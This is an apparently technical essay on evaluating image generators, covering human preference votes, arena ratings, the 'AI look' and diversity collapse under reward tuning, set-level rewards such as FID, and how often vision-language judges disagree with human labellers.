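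Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Each gap is about 70 points, so A leads C by about 141, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, although nobody has compared them. The prediction could fail if, for example, C were much better than A at lettering and voters often asked for signs and posters. A single rating also averages over every kind of prompt.

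The margins of error matter when two ratings are close. Ban and colleagues report Arena ratings of 1,204 ± 4 for Ideogram 4 before tuning and 1,224 ± 13 after. With a 20-point gain, the tuned version should win about 53% of votes against the original. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, the gain is only just larger than chance would explain. A separate study would need more than 2,000 comparisons to detect a difference that small.

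A panel much smaller than a public arena can sometimes produce a similar ranking. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had more than 40 AI researchers compare images from 14 generators. Ratings calculated from their answers correlated at 0.87 with those of ImgSys, a public arena. Only one person rated each pair, so the study is stronger evidence about the generators than about any particular image.

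### Which image is better, and where the fault is

An overall vote lets an image's strengths make up for its faults. Suppose a tuned generator is otherwise exactly as good as its base model, but 1% of its images contain a fused hand and lose every vote. Its win rate would be 49.5%, and detecting the difference from 50% would take about 78,000 comparisons. A reviewer looking for fused hands would probably find one in the first 299 images.

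Some errors also have little effect on the overall vote. Parthasarathy and colleagues asked about six separate qualities and overall preference for the same pairs. Overall preference correlated strongly with every quality except whether the requested objects were present. A generator could therefore start leaving out requested objects and lose few votes.

The meaning of a preference also depends on the instructions. Xu and colleagues told their annotators that an image with fewer faults should usually rank above one that matches the prompt better. Kirstain and colleagues collected votes from users who had written the prompts themselves and chose the image they preferred. A generator that makes images with few faults but doesn't follow the prompt might do better with Xu's annotators than with Kirstain's users.

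In fault marking, the rater records what is wrong with each image. Before ranking the images, Xu and colleagues' annotators ticked boxes for specific problems, and on average 21% of images had a body problem, such as a distorted or extra limb. A ranking can't provide that figure, because one image ranks first even if every image has a distorted hand.

Reviewers learn more if the rater also has to click on the fault. Two raters may both answer "yes" to a question about faults when one means the hand and the other means a misspelt sign, and the clicks reveal this. Clicks also let reviewers check whether hands got worse while lettering improved. However, marking faults takes longer. People searching for flaws may also find ones that would never bother an ordinary viewer, so the protocol keeps a separate question about appeal.

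Raters who see only one image from each generator cannot detect diversity collapse, whichever of the two questions they answer. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators compared whole sets of images for the same prompt. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.57 and 0.58 for prompts from two sources and 0.33 for prompts from a third. They sometimes disagreed because both sets were relevant.

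### Cost, speed and disagreement

A developer training a large generator could afford human comparison, although critics object that it costs too much and takes too long. Otani and colleagues paid five cents per rating and collected 15,000 ratings within 30 hours, for about $750 before any platform fees. At those rates, 780 comparisons would cost $39 and take less than two hours. Careful comparisons at full size would cost more, but even ten times as much would be affordable for such a developer.

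The objection is much stronger during training. A run that scores 1,000 images at each of 1,000 steps would need a million ratings, which at the same rates would cost $50,000 and take 12 weeks. Supporters of human comparison therefore use automatic scores to guide training and ask people to check a few versions of the generator along the way. But a hack that starts just after one check can continue until the next, and the developer then has to go back to an earlier version.

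The other common objection is that people disagree too much to be a standard. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in strictness. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators labelled the same 168 images, and pairs of annotators gave the same label 58% of the time on average. The strictest annotator's labels averaged 0.82 and the most lenient's 1.26. In one round of labelling for *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, two people disagreed about 46 images, and the same person was stricter on 44 of them. Differences in strictness mostly cancel out if each rater judges both generators' images for the same prompts.

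Raters also agree more often when the questions are more specific. In *NegT2IBench*, three raters gave the same answer to 84.9% of the statements about an image's content. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three raters scored images on a five-point scale. They gave the same score to only about 25% of the images, though their scores were within one point of each other for about 85%.

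Some disagreement is a matter of taste, and a good study should report it. An even split can mean that nobody sees a difference or that two groups have opposite preferences. When Otani and colleagues plotted 60 ratings per image, the ratings for some images had several peaks, which an average would hide. Averaging many votes removes individual quirks but keeps any taste that most voters share, such as a liking for strong colour, and a generator can learn to exploit that shared taste.

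## The view that human approval can be gamed too

Even a careful vote is only a proxy for how well a generator serves its users. A generator can win an honest blind comparison and still get worse for them, because the vote records only which of two pictures someone preferred at one moment. The voter often didn't write the prompt and will never use the picture.

Suppose a publisher needs covers for thirty novels. Generator B beats generator A in 60% of blind votes on single covers because it gives every scene golden light and a softly blurred background. On a shelf together, B's covers look like thirty copies of one book, and the publisher would rather have A's. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the win rate and the publisher's needs are a hackable pair. A bigger study of the same kind would not reveal the problem, since ten thousand voters would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

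### Krea's argument about the "AI look"

Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes the "AI look" as waxy skin, overly smooth textures and generic compositions. Krea (2025) offered an explanation for this look in *Open Weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, its July 31 post announcing the release of an image generator it had developed with Black Forest Labs.

Krea partly blamed automatic scores. It found that the LAION aesthetics predictor favours pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Developers use such scores to choose training images, so this bias can enter a generator before any post-training. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on the argument, makes the same criticism of PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, and adds that these scores rank images from current, stronger generators poorly.

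Krea accepts that pooling many people's votes helps with lettering, anatomy and prompt-following, where there is a right answer, but says it does harm on questions of style. If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a generator tuned on both sets of votes will satisfy neither.

This could happen even if everyone votes carefully. Suppose three equally large groups of users ask for "a portrait". The first group likes fashion photography best, the second likes minimalist drawings and the third likes grainy snapshots. All three rank a glossy, softly lit portrait second. In a vote between the glossy portrait and any one of the other styles, two of the three groups choose the glossy one, giving it 67% of the votes.

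A reward model that learned these votes perfectly would score the glossy portrait 0.69 points higher than each of the others, because e^0.69 is about 2. If the generator started out making the four styles equally often, fully optimizing the training objective with β = 0.1 would lead it to make the glossy portrait 99.7% of the time. Almost everyone would then get their second choice, even though the reward model made no mistake. Real runs stop short of that optimum, and a user who names a style in the prompt gives the generator more information about what they want.

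### Independent evidence on the scores

An outside audit supports part of what Krea says about the LAION predictor. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that images whose captions mention women were more likely to score at least 6.5, a common threshold for choosing training images, than those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The predictor also gave higher scores to realistic images and to western and Japanese art. The audit covered about 1.2 billion images from the LAION collection and about 330,000 artworks from two others, according to *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), which summarises it. The audit traced the higher scores for realism to the predictor's training images, which were mostly photographs and were rated largely by English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts.

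That history fits Krea's list of biases better than it fits the theory of averaging. If a narrow group of raters produced the look, the remedy would be to recruit more varied raters, but if averaging produced it, doing so would make it worse. Krea acted on the averaging explanation and tuned its 2025 generator to its own team's preferences.

In *Position*, a paper against tuning every generator to one standard of beauty, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user wants something unattractive. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary photo captions to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as dim light, blur or a gloomy mood. Each generator made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The researchers then gave several reward models the rewritten caption and both images to see which image the models would score higher.

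One rewritten prompt asked for a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus. HPSv3 gave 14.56 to a conventional picture and 11.89 to the gloomy one that matched the request. Over all the pairs, it scored the image that fitted the prompt higher only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. HPSv2.1 did so 57% of the time and PickScore 85%. The plain image-text networks CLIP and BLIP, on which several preference scores are built, reached 91% and 97%, so the prompts were not too difficult for networks of that kind. Training on preferences had apparently made some of the scores favour conventional images over ones that matched the prompt.

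The generators showed a similar pattern. The table gives the average fall in HPSv3 score from the conventional image to the unconventional one, both scored against the original caption. A larger fall means the generator's output lost more of its conventional appeal when it was prompted for an unconventional image.

| Generator | What it was tuned towards | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 1.1 |
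| Flux Dev | The starting point for DanceFlux | 3.2 |
| Flux Krea | The Krea team's taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned | PickScore | 2.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | The starting point for the version above | 5.2 |
| Nano Banana | Not published | 9.4 |

About 64% of the time, DanceFlux's second image was no closer to the unconventional request than its first. The version of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore did better than the table suggests, because Guo and colleagues found no significant drop in how often it followed the request, although its images stayed prettier than those of the model it was tuned from. Flux Krea's result is weaker evidence for Krea's approach than it looks, because its training began from a rawer model than Flux Dev. The researchers say that this, or light tuning, may explain its flexibility.

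### The case for the popular style

A style that most raters choose may be one that most people like. Portrait photographers blur backgrounds on purpose, and many customers pay for it. Somebody who makes one birthday card a year won't see enough glossy pictures to tire of them, so a single vote roughly measures what matters to that person. The complaint about sameness comes mostly from enthusiasts and professionals, and a developer who tuned a general product to please them could disappoint everyone else.

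Guo and colleagues' results are also weaker evidence against human voting than against reward models. They used a large vision-language model to decide which image fitted each rewritten prompt, and its choices agreed well with people's, with a chance-corrected score of 0.80. People who could see the prompt evidently recognised that the gloomy bus was the right image. HPSv3 failed to predict that judgement, which is an argument for repairing it or for asking people directly.

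Google's image generator Nano Banana suggests that a model can suit popular taste and still be flexible. Its ordinary images averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, within the range of 10 to 15 that the researchers call typical of highly aesthetic AI images. Its images also changed more than any other generator's when the prompt asked for something else. A developer could therefore keep the popular style as the default and let users turn it off. Guo and colleagues accept a majority default on roughly those terms. They object to a default that overrides an explicit request, because a minority of users then cannot get what they want at all.

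Krea has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the alternative. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the partner's announcement of the 2025 generator, calls the generator "opinionated" and offers commercial licences. Although Krea's argument puts human preference tests in doubt, the announcement cites such tests to say that the generator beats earlier open models and matches the company's own FLUX1.1 [pro]. It gives no figures. A year later, Lee and colleagues reported that Krea 2 was in the top ten on the firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which ranks generators by votes, and second among independent laboratories. On its code page, Krea claims first place among them.

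The company also kept training on human approval. The main reward in the last tuning stage of Krea 2 is an aesthetic model that learned from preference pairs. For an earlier stage, the annotators were Krea's own people, who knew the generator's quirks. This may well give a more coherent style than a public vote would, but it is still a proxy, and a generator could learn to please Krea's annotators without pleasing the company's customers.

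### Evidence that would settle it

One side attributes a 60% win rate for the glossy style to preference, while the other attributes it to a first impression that would wear off. Three kinds of study could distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers could have participants vote, work with images from both generators for a month without knowing which was which, and then vote again. If support for the glossy generator fell from 60% to 45%, the first vote would have measured a preference that didn't last. If support stayed at 60%, the case for the majority view would be much stronger. Participants would have to see the same number of images from each generator, because people might tire of whichever style they saw more.

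Customers' choices while using a generator are better evidence than their opinions of it. A company could assign customers at random to one of two generators and record which images they publish, how many attempts they need, and how often they add phrases such as "no blurred background". The assignment has to be random because customers who choose Krea's generator may already dislike the usual look. The records need some interpretation, since a customer who makes twenty versions may be frustrated or enjoying the process. If the company trained on these records, they would also become another proxy.

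The third kind of study would split the results by rater group. A 60% win rate for the glossy image can mean that every rater picks it 60% of the time, or that four fifths of raters pick it 70% of the time and the other fifth only 20%. In the second case, a single generator tuned on the pooled votes would fail a fifth of its users, and a developer could serve them better with a separate style setting. Researchers should fix the groups before the vote, for example professional illustrators and occasional users, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing the raters will find a difference by chance.

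### Picking the version that voters like

A developer can also exploit a public vote without training on it, by entering many versions and publishing the one that wins. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from language models, and found that a few companies could test several versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

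The paper's case is about language models, so it is not evidence that developers do this on image arenas, but the same arithmetic would apply there. The Arena ratings of Ban and colleagues' tuned image generators had margins of error of about 13 points. If a company entered 27 equally good versions with margins like that, the top scorer's rating would be about 13 points too high on average. That is a large share of the 20-point gain that Ban and colleagues reported for Ideogram 4, although nothing suggests that they picked their version this way.

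New votes on the winning version would remove the luck, but that version would still be the one whose style best suits the voters. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole generators instead of images, with the public as the judge. If voters prefer strong colour at first sight, the company will end up releasing the version with the strongest colour, even if nobody there intended it.

### Why one image or one pair cannot show collapse

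Diversity collapse is the clearest case in which individually correct votes can produce a bad overall result. At a 2026 conference, Krea's Lee showed four images that Krea 2 had made for the prompt "burning skull" above four from a model labelled "ChatGPT 2" (AI Engineer, 2026). Krea 2's images differed a lot. The other model's images were each acceptable alone, but all were orange skulls in similar compositions. Krea chose the prompt and the images, so the slide illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

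In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed that generators tuned with reinforcement learning reach high scores by settling on a narrow range of output, such as a single style or constant overexposure. They classify this as a form of reward hacking. Their gallery shows faces, styles, layouts and tones becoming alike across different prompts under two common tuning methods, alongside more varied pictures from their own method.

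An average of single-image scores cannot detect a loss of diversity. If a developer replaces a hundred images with a hundred copies of the highest-scoring one, the average can only rise or stay the same. Pairwise votes miss the loss too, because no voter knows that the next voter will see almost the same image. Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest made this point in January 2024. To reward diversity, they had to score a whole batch of images together and give every image in it the same reward.

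A set-level measure takes several images at once. A simple one is the average distance between all pairs in a set of n images:

D = (2 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ d(i, j), over all pairs i < j

For a small example worked by hand, let d be the share of four features (colour, medium, camera angle and background) on which two images differ.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Orange, photo, front, black | Orange, photo, front, black |
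| Image 2 | Orange, photo, front, black | Blue, ink drawing, side, white |
| Image 3 | Orange, photo, front, black | Orange, painting, side, desert |
| Image 4 | Orange, photo, front, grey | Green, photo, from below, black |

Four images make six pairs. For generator A, three pairs are identical and three differ only in the background, so the distances add up to 0.75 and D is 0.13. For generator B, the distances are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, and D is 0.83. A voter shown image 1 from each generator would see two equally good skulls.

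In practice, researchers calculate the distance from the numbers that an image network assigns to each picture, so they do not have to name the features themselves. The result depends on which features the network detects. A high D also does not guarantee quality, since a set of unrelated images, such as a burning skull, a teapot, a bicycle and a cloud, would score very well. Reviewers therefore need to check prompt match separately and compare D with that of the frozen base model.

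They also have to choose which images to put in the set. Four images for one prompt can show whether repeated requests give the same picture, but not whether a generator uses the same style and layout for a castle, a dentist and a wedding. Chen and colleagues' gallery shows this second kind of collapse. To detect it, reviewers need a set of images for different prompts, and some of the distance between those images will come from their different subjects.

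### Paying for variety during training

A developer can also train on a set-level measure that can detect collapse. Krea tried this with its prompt expander, the language model that rewrites users' short prompts for Krea 2. Lee and colleagues trained the expander with rewards for the quality of the finished images and for faithfulness to the original request. They found that such an expander can learn a single safe, high-scoring style, especially when the image rewards dominate.

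The team added a reward for visual differences among images in the same prompt group, measured with an image network named DINOv3. They then tried to phase it out during training. Once its weight became too small, the expander quickly collapsed to less varied images, so they kept the reward active to the end.

The two sets of skulls suggest why the collapse could be sudden. Suppose generator A's images average 8 for quality, generator B's average 7.5, and the total reward is quality plus w times D. The varied set then gets the higher reward if w is above about 0.71. Below that, the uniform set does, and further training favours it even though it scores only slightly higher for quality. Lee and colleagues describe the finding in a few sentences without measurements, and it concerns the expander, not the image generator. Still, the finding shows that a team trying to avoid a house style got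 one anyway when it relied mainly on rewards for single images.

Li, Xu and colleagues go further in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (ICML, 2026) and use a set-level score, FID, as the only reward. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. It normally requires about 50,000 images, far too many to generate for each training update. It also gives one score for the whole set, which doesn't show which images improved it.

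The team's solution is to keep a reference set of 5,000 generated images and swap a few at a time:

1. Generate 50 new images and put them in place of 50 old ones of the same classes, such as zebras for zebras.
2. Calculate FID for the changed set. The lower it is, the higher the reward for those 50 images.
3. Repeat this for other groups of 50 and compare their rewards.
4. Update the generator with the best quarter of the new images.
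5. After every ten updates, make a fresh reference set with the current generator.

Unlike a preference score, this reward depends on what the rest of the set lacks. Suppose 60 of 100 generated zebras face left and 40 face right, while the real photographs are evenly split. If direction is the only feature, with −1 for left and +1 for right, the distance to the real photographs is 0.04. Replacing ten left-facing zebras with right-facing ones lowers it to 0, while replacing ten right-facing zebras with left-facing ones raises it to 0.17. A judge that scores images one at a time would have no basis for preferring either direction.

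The main test used SiT, a generator that takes a class name instead of a written prompt. Training with the new reward lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77 in 450 steps. The team also trained the same generator on ImageReward until that score stopped rising. Its FID rose to 34.26, and the images became very similar, with strange rainbow patterns. Comparing the two FID figures is unfair because only one run trained on FID, but the loss of variety is obvious in the pictures.

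Since FID can fall when a generator merely matches the class statistics of real photographs, Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with features from DINOv2, a network that learned without class labels. That distance also fell, from 230.39 to 164.88, so the gain was not confined to the network used in training. Coverage, one measure of how much of the real collection the generated images represent, rose from 0.870 to 0.895, but recall, another measure of the same thing, fell from 0.753 to 0.726. The improvement therefore came at least partly from more realistic images, and the evidence that the method preserves diversity is stronger than the evidence that it increases it.

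In a lighter version of the method, the team used the reward to decide how to average the weights of eight saved versions of a generator named EDM2, without changing the generator's training. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smallest model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the next size up. The starting figures already came from an extensive search for good averages, so the small gains are unsurprising.

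All of these experiments used ImageNet, where every image belongs to one of 1,000 known classes. Li and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build a suitable reference set for open-ended written prompts. Someone would also have to choose the real images, which reopens the dispute over taste. If a developer picked them with the LAION predictor, the reward would push the generator to reproduce the full variety of a collection that already leans towards realistic pictures and, if Krea is right, soft textures and blurred backgrounds.

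## Whether automated judges see what people see

Every remedy for reward hacking depends on somebody checking the images, and people can check only a small share of them. A developer can use a vision-language model (VLM) to check every image in a training run if the VLM finds the same faults as people do, but a VLM that misses the same faults as the reward model will mostly confirm the reward model's mistakes.

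An automated judge can be accurate on ordinary images but much less accurate on images that a generator or search method produced by optimizing for a high score. The optimized images are the ones that matter for reward hacking, and a judge's average agreement with people doesn't show how accurate it is on them.

### People and judges on the same images

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (November 2026) offers the most direct comparison. It tested two ways of getting correct pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One was a public version tuned with reinforcement learning on the score from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. The other was best-of-16, which keeps one of 16 images from the untuned base model.

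The study used InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, to choose among the 16 images. It ran the model on each image with one yes/no question, whether the image showed the prompt. It kept the image with the highest probability of "yes" and compared it with one image from the tuned generator.

Two other systems then judged the images. The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt. The detector judge found the objects with the OWLv2 detector and applied GenEval's rules to them. It used a different detector from the training reward but the same colour classifier.

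The study used 398 prompts, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". Its main test, fixed before any test images were generated, counted an image as correct only if two automated judges, a detector and a vision-language model (VLM), both passed it. The tuned generator led by 9.3 percentage points on this test. It led by 9.6 points with the detector alone but trailed by 2.0 points with the VLM alone, a difference small enough to be chance. Because the result depended on the judge, the study then used human judges.

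The labellers were not authors of the study and could not see which generator had made an image. They marked statements such as "the laptop is left of the pizza" as true or false, and an image counted as correct only if every statement was true. The first check covered 796 images, two per prompt. The second used a new random sample, drawn after its plan was fixed. Two people independently labelled 133 of these images and agreed on 130.

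The table gives the tuned generator's lead in each check, in percentage points. A negative number means the picked images did better. The last two columns cover the images that people called wrong and show how many of them each judge passed.

| Judge | Lead, first check | Lead, second check | Wrong picked images passed | Wrong tuned images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 6.5 | | |
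| Detector judge | 10.8 | 10.3 | 14%, 17% | 9%, 7% |
| VLM judge (Qwen3-VL-8B) | −0.5 | −3.5 | 35%, 41% | 19%, 7% |
| Second VLM judge (Idefics3-8B) | 3.8 | 0.8 | 32%, 36% | 18%, 10% |
| Larger VLM judge (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 33%, 36% | 15%, 8% |

People and the VLM judges disagreed most on the 79 prompts that asked for a position. People put the tuned generator ahead by 37 points in the first check and 39 in the second. The VLM judge put it ahead by 6.3 and 10.1 points, and the second VLM judge by 16.5 in both. On the other 319 prompts, people found the two methods about level. A developer who trusted the VLM judge would therefore have missed most of the tuned generator's one clear advantage.

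Part of this disagreement may come from different readings of "right of". The labellers' written rules accepted the phrase only if one object was beside the other, not in front of it or inside it. A judge that applied it more loosely would pass more of the base model's layouts. But the developer would still get a misleading answer about whether the images satisfied the people who looked at them.

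The two checks are not fully independent. They used the same prompts and drew on the same stored images, so 140 of the 398 picked images appeared in both. Two people made most of the labels, and the prompts followed GenEval's simple templates. The result on positions is large enough to hold despite these weaknesses, but the overall lead of about 6 points is less certain.

### How choosing the best image selects for mistakes

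The base model wasn't trained against any judge, so the VLM judges' leniency towards its picked images probably comes from how those images were picked. Picking by score tends to select correct images, but also wrong ones that the picker scored too highly.

Suppose that, for a hard prompt, 1 image in 20 is correct. The picker gives a high score to every correct image and, by mistake, to 1 in 20 of the wrong ones. On random images it seems excellent, because it rejects 95% of the wrong ones.

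Now suppose the picker chooses from 16 images, at random if several have high scores. The chosen image is correct 41% of the time and wrong but high-scoring 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, all 16 images have low scores. So 67% of the wrong choices are images that the picker scored as correct, compared with 5% of wrong images in general.

A second judge catches fewer of these mistakes when it shares more errors with the picker. Each second judge in this table also rejects 95% of random images that are wrong.

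| Second judge's errors | Wrong random images passed | Wrong picked images passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the picker's | 5% | 67% |
| Half of them shared | 5% | 34% |
| Unrelated to the picker's | 5% | 5% |

A test on random images cannot distinguish these three judges. The numbers in the example are invented, so it is partly luck that the 34% in the middle row is close to the VLM judges' result in the study.

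Picking still helps in the example, since it raises the share of correct images from 5% to 41%, but the share would appear to be 81% based on the picker's own scores. With 64 images to choose from, the apparent share would be almost 100% and the true share only 51%. The real picker also gained little from having more images to choose from. When an image had to pass both judges to count as correct, best-of-16 was correct for 58.8% of prompts and best-of-32 for 60.3%.

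The study's two automatic judges looked reliable until they were used to select images. Before the main comparison, a person checked 50 test images that both judges had passed, and all 50 were correct. In a third human check, people reviewed images selected from the base model's output by taking the first one that both judges passed. They rejected 8.4% of these images overall, and about one in five for position prompts.

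In a later part of that check, a labeller looked through up to eight base images per prompt and found a correct one for 79.1% of prompts. When the judges chose from the same eight, people accepted their choice for 69.8%. For 37 prompts, the judges chose a wrong image although a correct one was available. This evidence is weaker because one person saw each prompt's images in sequence and had several chances to accept a wrong one.

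*Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how search also makes a judge less reliable by changing which prompts get an image at all. Suppose a system generates up to 16 images for a prompt and releases the first that passes a judge. On an easy prompt, 90% of images pass and 5% of those are wrong. On a hard prompt, 5% pass and 60% of those are wrong. If the two prompts are equally common, 8% of released images would be wrong with one try per prompt. With up to 16 tries, the hard prompt gets an image 56% of the time instead of 5%, and 25% of released images are wrong.

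Yin and colleagues propose running the whole search on held-out prompts, checking the images it would release, and setting the judge's threshold from those. In a test with the generator FLUX and up to 16 images per prompt, the target was an average error score of at most 0.30. A threshold set from all candidate images gave 0.310, and one set from released images gave 0.162. The second threshold is stricter, so it may leave more prompts without an image. The VLM that measured these errors came from the same Qwen family as the one that guided the search, so it may have missed some. They repeated the comparison with a VLM from another family.

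Training against a judge should have a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring images more common whether or not the score is right. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* doesn't test this for VLM judges, since its generator was tuned with a reward from an object detector. Even without training, though, Sabour and colleagues' search for a clock showing 4:45 found an image that exploited a VLM's mistake.

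### Why more judges add less than expected

The picker and the first VLM judge both contain a Qwen3 language model, which could explain why they made the same mistakes. The study therefore added Idefics3-8B, a judge from another group that uses Llama 3.1. It was almost as lenient towards the wrong images the picker chose, so the problem wasn't confined to one family of models.

A larger judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, helped a little. It has four times as many parameters as the first VLM judge and answered the same questions. Averaged over both checks, it understated the tuned generator's lead by 4.9 points, compared with 8.0 for the smaller model, but it still passed about a third of the wrong picked images. Making the smaller judge stricter hardly helped. Raising the probability needed for a pass from 0.5 to 0.82 reduced the share of wrong picked images it passed in the second check from 40.9% to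 40.0%.

A short formula shows how such errors distort a comparison:

measured pass rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

The judge's overall pass rate is ps + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of images that people call correct, s is the share of those that the judge passes, and f is the share of wrong images that it passes. In the first check, the VLM judge passed 95% of the correct images from both sources. It passed 34.7% of the wrong picked images and 18.8% of the wrong images from the tuned generator. The formula gives overall pass rates of 77.1% for the picked images and 76.6% for the tuned generator, while people called 70.4% and 75.9% of the images correct.

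If f had been 18.8% for both sources, the judge would have reported a lead of 4.2 points for the tuned generator instead of 5.5. Errors that affect two generators equally therefore shrink the difference but keep the order right, while unequal errors can reverse the order.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, found both effects without any picking. They generated 6,240 images with Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev from prompts that asked for a given number of objects, such as chairs, or parts, such as dresser drawers. They compared people's verdicts on 2,280 of the images with those of five open VLMs, each used in several ways. Every combination of VLM and method showed a smaller gap between the two generators than people did, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. When the team added a third generator, Z-Image, all four methods they tried ranked it and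 FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from people.

Judges' verdicts also depended on the task they were given. A VLM correctly counted the six drawers in a picture of a dresser when asked only to count, but rejected the same picture when it also had the option of rejecting unsuitable images. Some judges gave a generator nearly the same average score as people did but disagreed with them about which images should pass. If a judge wrongly passes 10 images and wrongly fails 10 others, its average is still correct, but a developer who trains on its verdicts will reward 10 images that should have failed.

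The people in this audit were the paper's own authors, but when two of them both considered an image countable, their counts matched 98% of the time.

### When the judge resembles the reward

The detector judge in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* had a different flaw. It passed few wrong images, but in the first check it rejected 21% of the correct picked images and only 10% of the correct images from the tuned generator. This made the tuned generator's lead look almost twice as large as it was when people judged the images.

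Most of the imbalance came from colours. On prompts that asked for a colour, the judge passed 82% of the correct tuned images and 61% of the correct picked ones. The judge used the same colour classifier as the GenEval reward, so tuning had trained the generator to produce colours that this classifier recognised.

To test that explanation, the study replaced the classifier with SigLIP, a separately trained image-text network. The gap on colour prompts fell from about 23 points to 20.6 in the first check and 12.6 in the second, so the shared classifier explains only part of the bias. Tuning may have favoured colours that are easy to recognise for any system that cuts out each object and names its colour. The VLM judges, which are given the whole picture, were much less uneven on these prompts.

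The training reward matched people's judgments less closely than the detector judge did. On the 258 prompts whose objects GenEval's detector can recognize, the tuned generator led by 5.8 and 7.0 points in people's judgments, but by 16.7 and 14.7 points under the reward. People still judged the tuned images better, so this isn't a clear case of reward hacking, but the reward greatly overstated the improvement.

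Requiring both judges to pass an image did not cancel their opposite errors. The combined rule kept out most wrong images but also rejected the correct ones that the detector judge failed, and it gave a lead of 10.1 points in both checks. Averaging the two judges' leads would have given about 5 points in the first check, close to people's 5.5, but only 3.4 in the second, where people saw 6.5. Without the human labels, nobody could have known which of these figures to trust. The judges' disagreement was still useful because it prompted the collection of those labels. Two VLM judges that shared their errors might not have disagreed enough to prompt it.

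### Agreeing for different reasons

A judge can also give the same overall verdict as people while relying on different qualities of the image. Parthasarathy and colleagues tested this by asking five multimodal models from 2024 the same questions about pairs of images that they had asked human raters. GPT-4o's ratings of overall preference correlated with people's at 0.46, and those of the much smaller PickScore at 0.50.

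Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall preferences correlated strongly with whether the requested objects were present, while people's correlated only weakly. GPT-4o's ratings of separate qualities, such as style and anatomy, were almost unrelated to one another, but several of people's ratings were related. For example, people tended to mark down anatomy and other artifacts together.

Agreement between an automated judge and people before a generator is tuned doesn't show that they will agree afterward. If clean hands and correct objects usually occur in the same images, a judge that scores only the objects will agree with people who care about the hands. If tuning then makes the objects more reliable and the hands worse, the judge's scores will rise while people's scores fall.

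The researchers also built simple tests that each measured one quality. For anatomy, they rendered a three-dimensional human body with joints bent normally in half the pictures and impossibly in the rest. For composition, they asked whether one household object was on the stated side of another. The table gives accuracy on these tests, where guessing would score about 50%.

| | Anatomy | Composition | Style |
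|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% | 79% |
| Best of the five general models | 52.0% | 75.2% | 62.7% |
| Best model trained for the task | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Training on the task brought the models close to human accuracy on composition and style, but not on anatomy. The general models often misclassified normal bodies as impossible when the person was running or kicking a ball. If such a judge supplied the reward, a generator could raise its score by drawing people only in still, standing poses.

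Asking the models to estimate the joint angles first didn't help. Their estimates were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that the cause is the image encoders, which learned from captions that name the objects in a picture but seldom describe its geometry.

These are old models, and current ones may do much better. The human evaluator scored 78.2%, so some of the rendered bodies were also hard for a person to classify. The result is stronger evidence that overall agreement can hide a specific weakness than it is evidence that today's judges still have this one.

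### Faults that judges catch and miss

Automated judges are now fairly good at checking whether an image contains what the prompt requested. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a vision-language model's ratings correlated most strongly with people's on prompt relevance, at 0.70, and agreement was about as high as between two people. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, both automated judges counted whole objects correctly in 47 of 50 test images meant to show five. They failed the study's reliability test for six and seven objects, so its prompts asked for no more than five.

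Counting parts is harder. Li and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the tasks where open models did worst. One task was to count the leaflets on a clover in images whose prompts had asked for three or four. GPT-5.5 matched people's count only 60% of the time on images that people considered countable. Claude Opus 4.7's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.43. Both models are far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter judges, so the problem is not limited to small models.

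Automated judges are also weaker at spotting visible faults. *ImagenWorld* found that its VLM agreed with people about artifacts less often than people agreed with one another. The VLM was too lenient towards unreadable text, misaligned layouts and glitches at the edges of objects. Krea's team made the same complaint about general-purpose judges. However, Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward, which uses a general-purpose judge, usually ranked the clean image higher.

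In *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a collection for testing whether VLMs understand visible faults, the selected artifacts appeared most often in hands and limbs. A judge with a good average over all kinds of fault could still do poorly on these.

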